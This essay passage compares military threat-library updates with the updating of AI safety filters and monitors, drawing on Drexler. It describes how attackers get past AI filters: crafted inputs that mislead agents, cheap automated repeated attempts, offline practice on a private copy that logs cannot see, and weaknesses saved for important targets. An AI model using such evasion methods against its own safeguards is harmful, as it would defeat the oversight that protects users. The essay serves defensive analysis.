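A direct test would set the same attackers against three defences: bounded tools that people update, bounded tools that other AI services update, and a general agent. Researchers would give each defence the same computing power and information. They would have to let the attackers switch methods, and they would count the total harm, including any that the defence itself caused. The military record covers only the first of these defences.

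A defence that goes wrong could do considerable harm. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers can construct inputs that make an AI system produce the results they want. Attackers could gain much more by misleading an agent with permission to change settings, close accounts and rewrite other defences than by misleading a filter that can only block requests.

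### Copying an answer to every user

Updates are usually far easier to deliver in software. Drexler writes that people have to train each new person separately, whereas an AI system can pass on a skill "at the cost of a software download". Technicians had to install a jammer in each vehicle, but a developer that runs a filter on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, without their having to know about the update or install it. If customers run their own copies, some will keep using the old version.

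Testing an update still takes time and effort. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. That means it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests a day, and fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are attacks. If a hurried update catches two more attacks but doubles the rate of false alarms, another 10,000 harmless requests are blocked each day. Programmers of warning receivers face the same trade-off when they widen an entry in the library.

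Identical copies also share the same weaknesses. The 14 kinds of jammer in Iraq were hard to keep up to date, but a trigger that got past one kind might fail against another. Drexler recommends several independently developed systems that check each other, which would restore some of that variety but require writing and testing more updates.

His argument for pooled experience also needs adjusting when there is an enemy. He describes self-driving cars whose maker collects the experience of the whole fleet, improves the software, tests it and sends it to every car. If the maker corrects each new error soon after it first occurs, a car in a fleet of a million has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting that error. This works for accidents, because nobody chooses when they happen. An attacker who finds a weakness can use it against 1,000 of the million copies before anyone corrects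 it, which raises the chance for each copy to one in 1,000.

### Cheap attempts, seen and unseen

A bomber who wants to test a new trigger has to build a bomb, plant it and risk being caught. An attacker on a computer can often automate his attempts. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

- 1 − 0.999ⁿ

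If a filter stops 99.9% of single attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer can recognise the attacker and shuts him out after 50 failures, that chance falls to about 5%. The same filter may therefore be weak or strong, depending on how the developer responds to failed attempts.

Automation can also shorten the interval between enemy changes. If attackers change their method every hour and an update takes a day, the defenders are always out of date by the lag yardstick, even though a day would be an excellent time for updating a threat library. Defenders can also use automation to search for weaknesses before they release a tool. They can run far more trials on a filter than an air force can fly against a real radar.

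Developers may also see more than soldiers with jammers did, because a company that hosts a chatbot can log every request, including those its filter blocked. From the log, developers could notice attackers getting closer to success and update the filter before anyone got through.

But an attacker with his own copy of the system can practise unobserved, and his first visible attempt may succeed. Even a complete log may not help much in that case, because a request that fools the filter is logged as an ordinary one. The defenders are then like an air force that has never recorded an enemy's reserve mode.

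An enemy who discovers a weakness has a reason to save it for an important target, so the weakness may never cause a small failure first. This is a problem for Drexler's argument that AI developers will learn from small failures before they meet large ones, as aircraft designers learned from crashes of small aircraft before they built large ones.

Drexler's plan for security also relies on giving defenders a very large advantage in resources. The United States had such an advantage over insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, but still did not stop the bombs. The comparison is imperfect because Drexler assumes defenders who prepare before the threat appears and can watch for it effectively, and the American forces did neither. By May 2025 Drexler was warning against betting on victory in an AI arms race, arguing that uncertainty about military AI makes cooperation the better route to security.

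### What an update time would have to include

Neither Drexler's chapters on security nor Gwern's essay gives a measured update time for any deployed AI filter or monitor. For a comparison with the military figures, a developer would need to report four dates: when the attack first worked, when staff noticed it, when they released a fix, and when the fix reached all users. The harm done in the meantime and the change in false alarms would show whether the update was worth having.

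The first date is the hardest to establish, since staff may have to search old logs for an attack they have only just learned to recognise. Without it, a developer's figure would leave out the earliest part of the delay, as the Air Force's deadlines do by starting only at validation.
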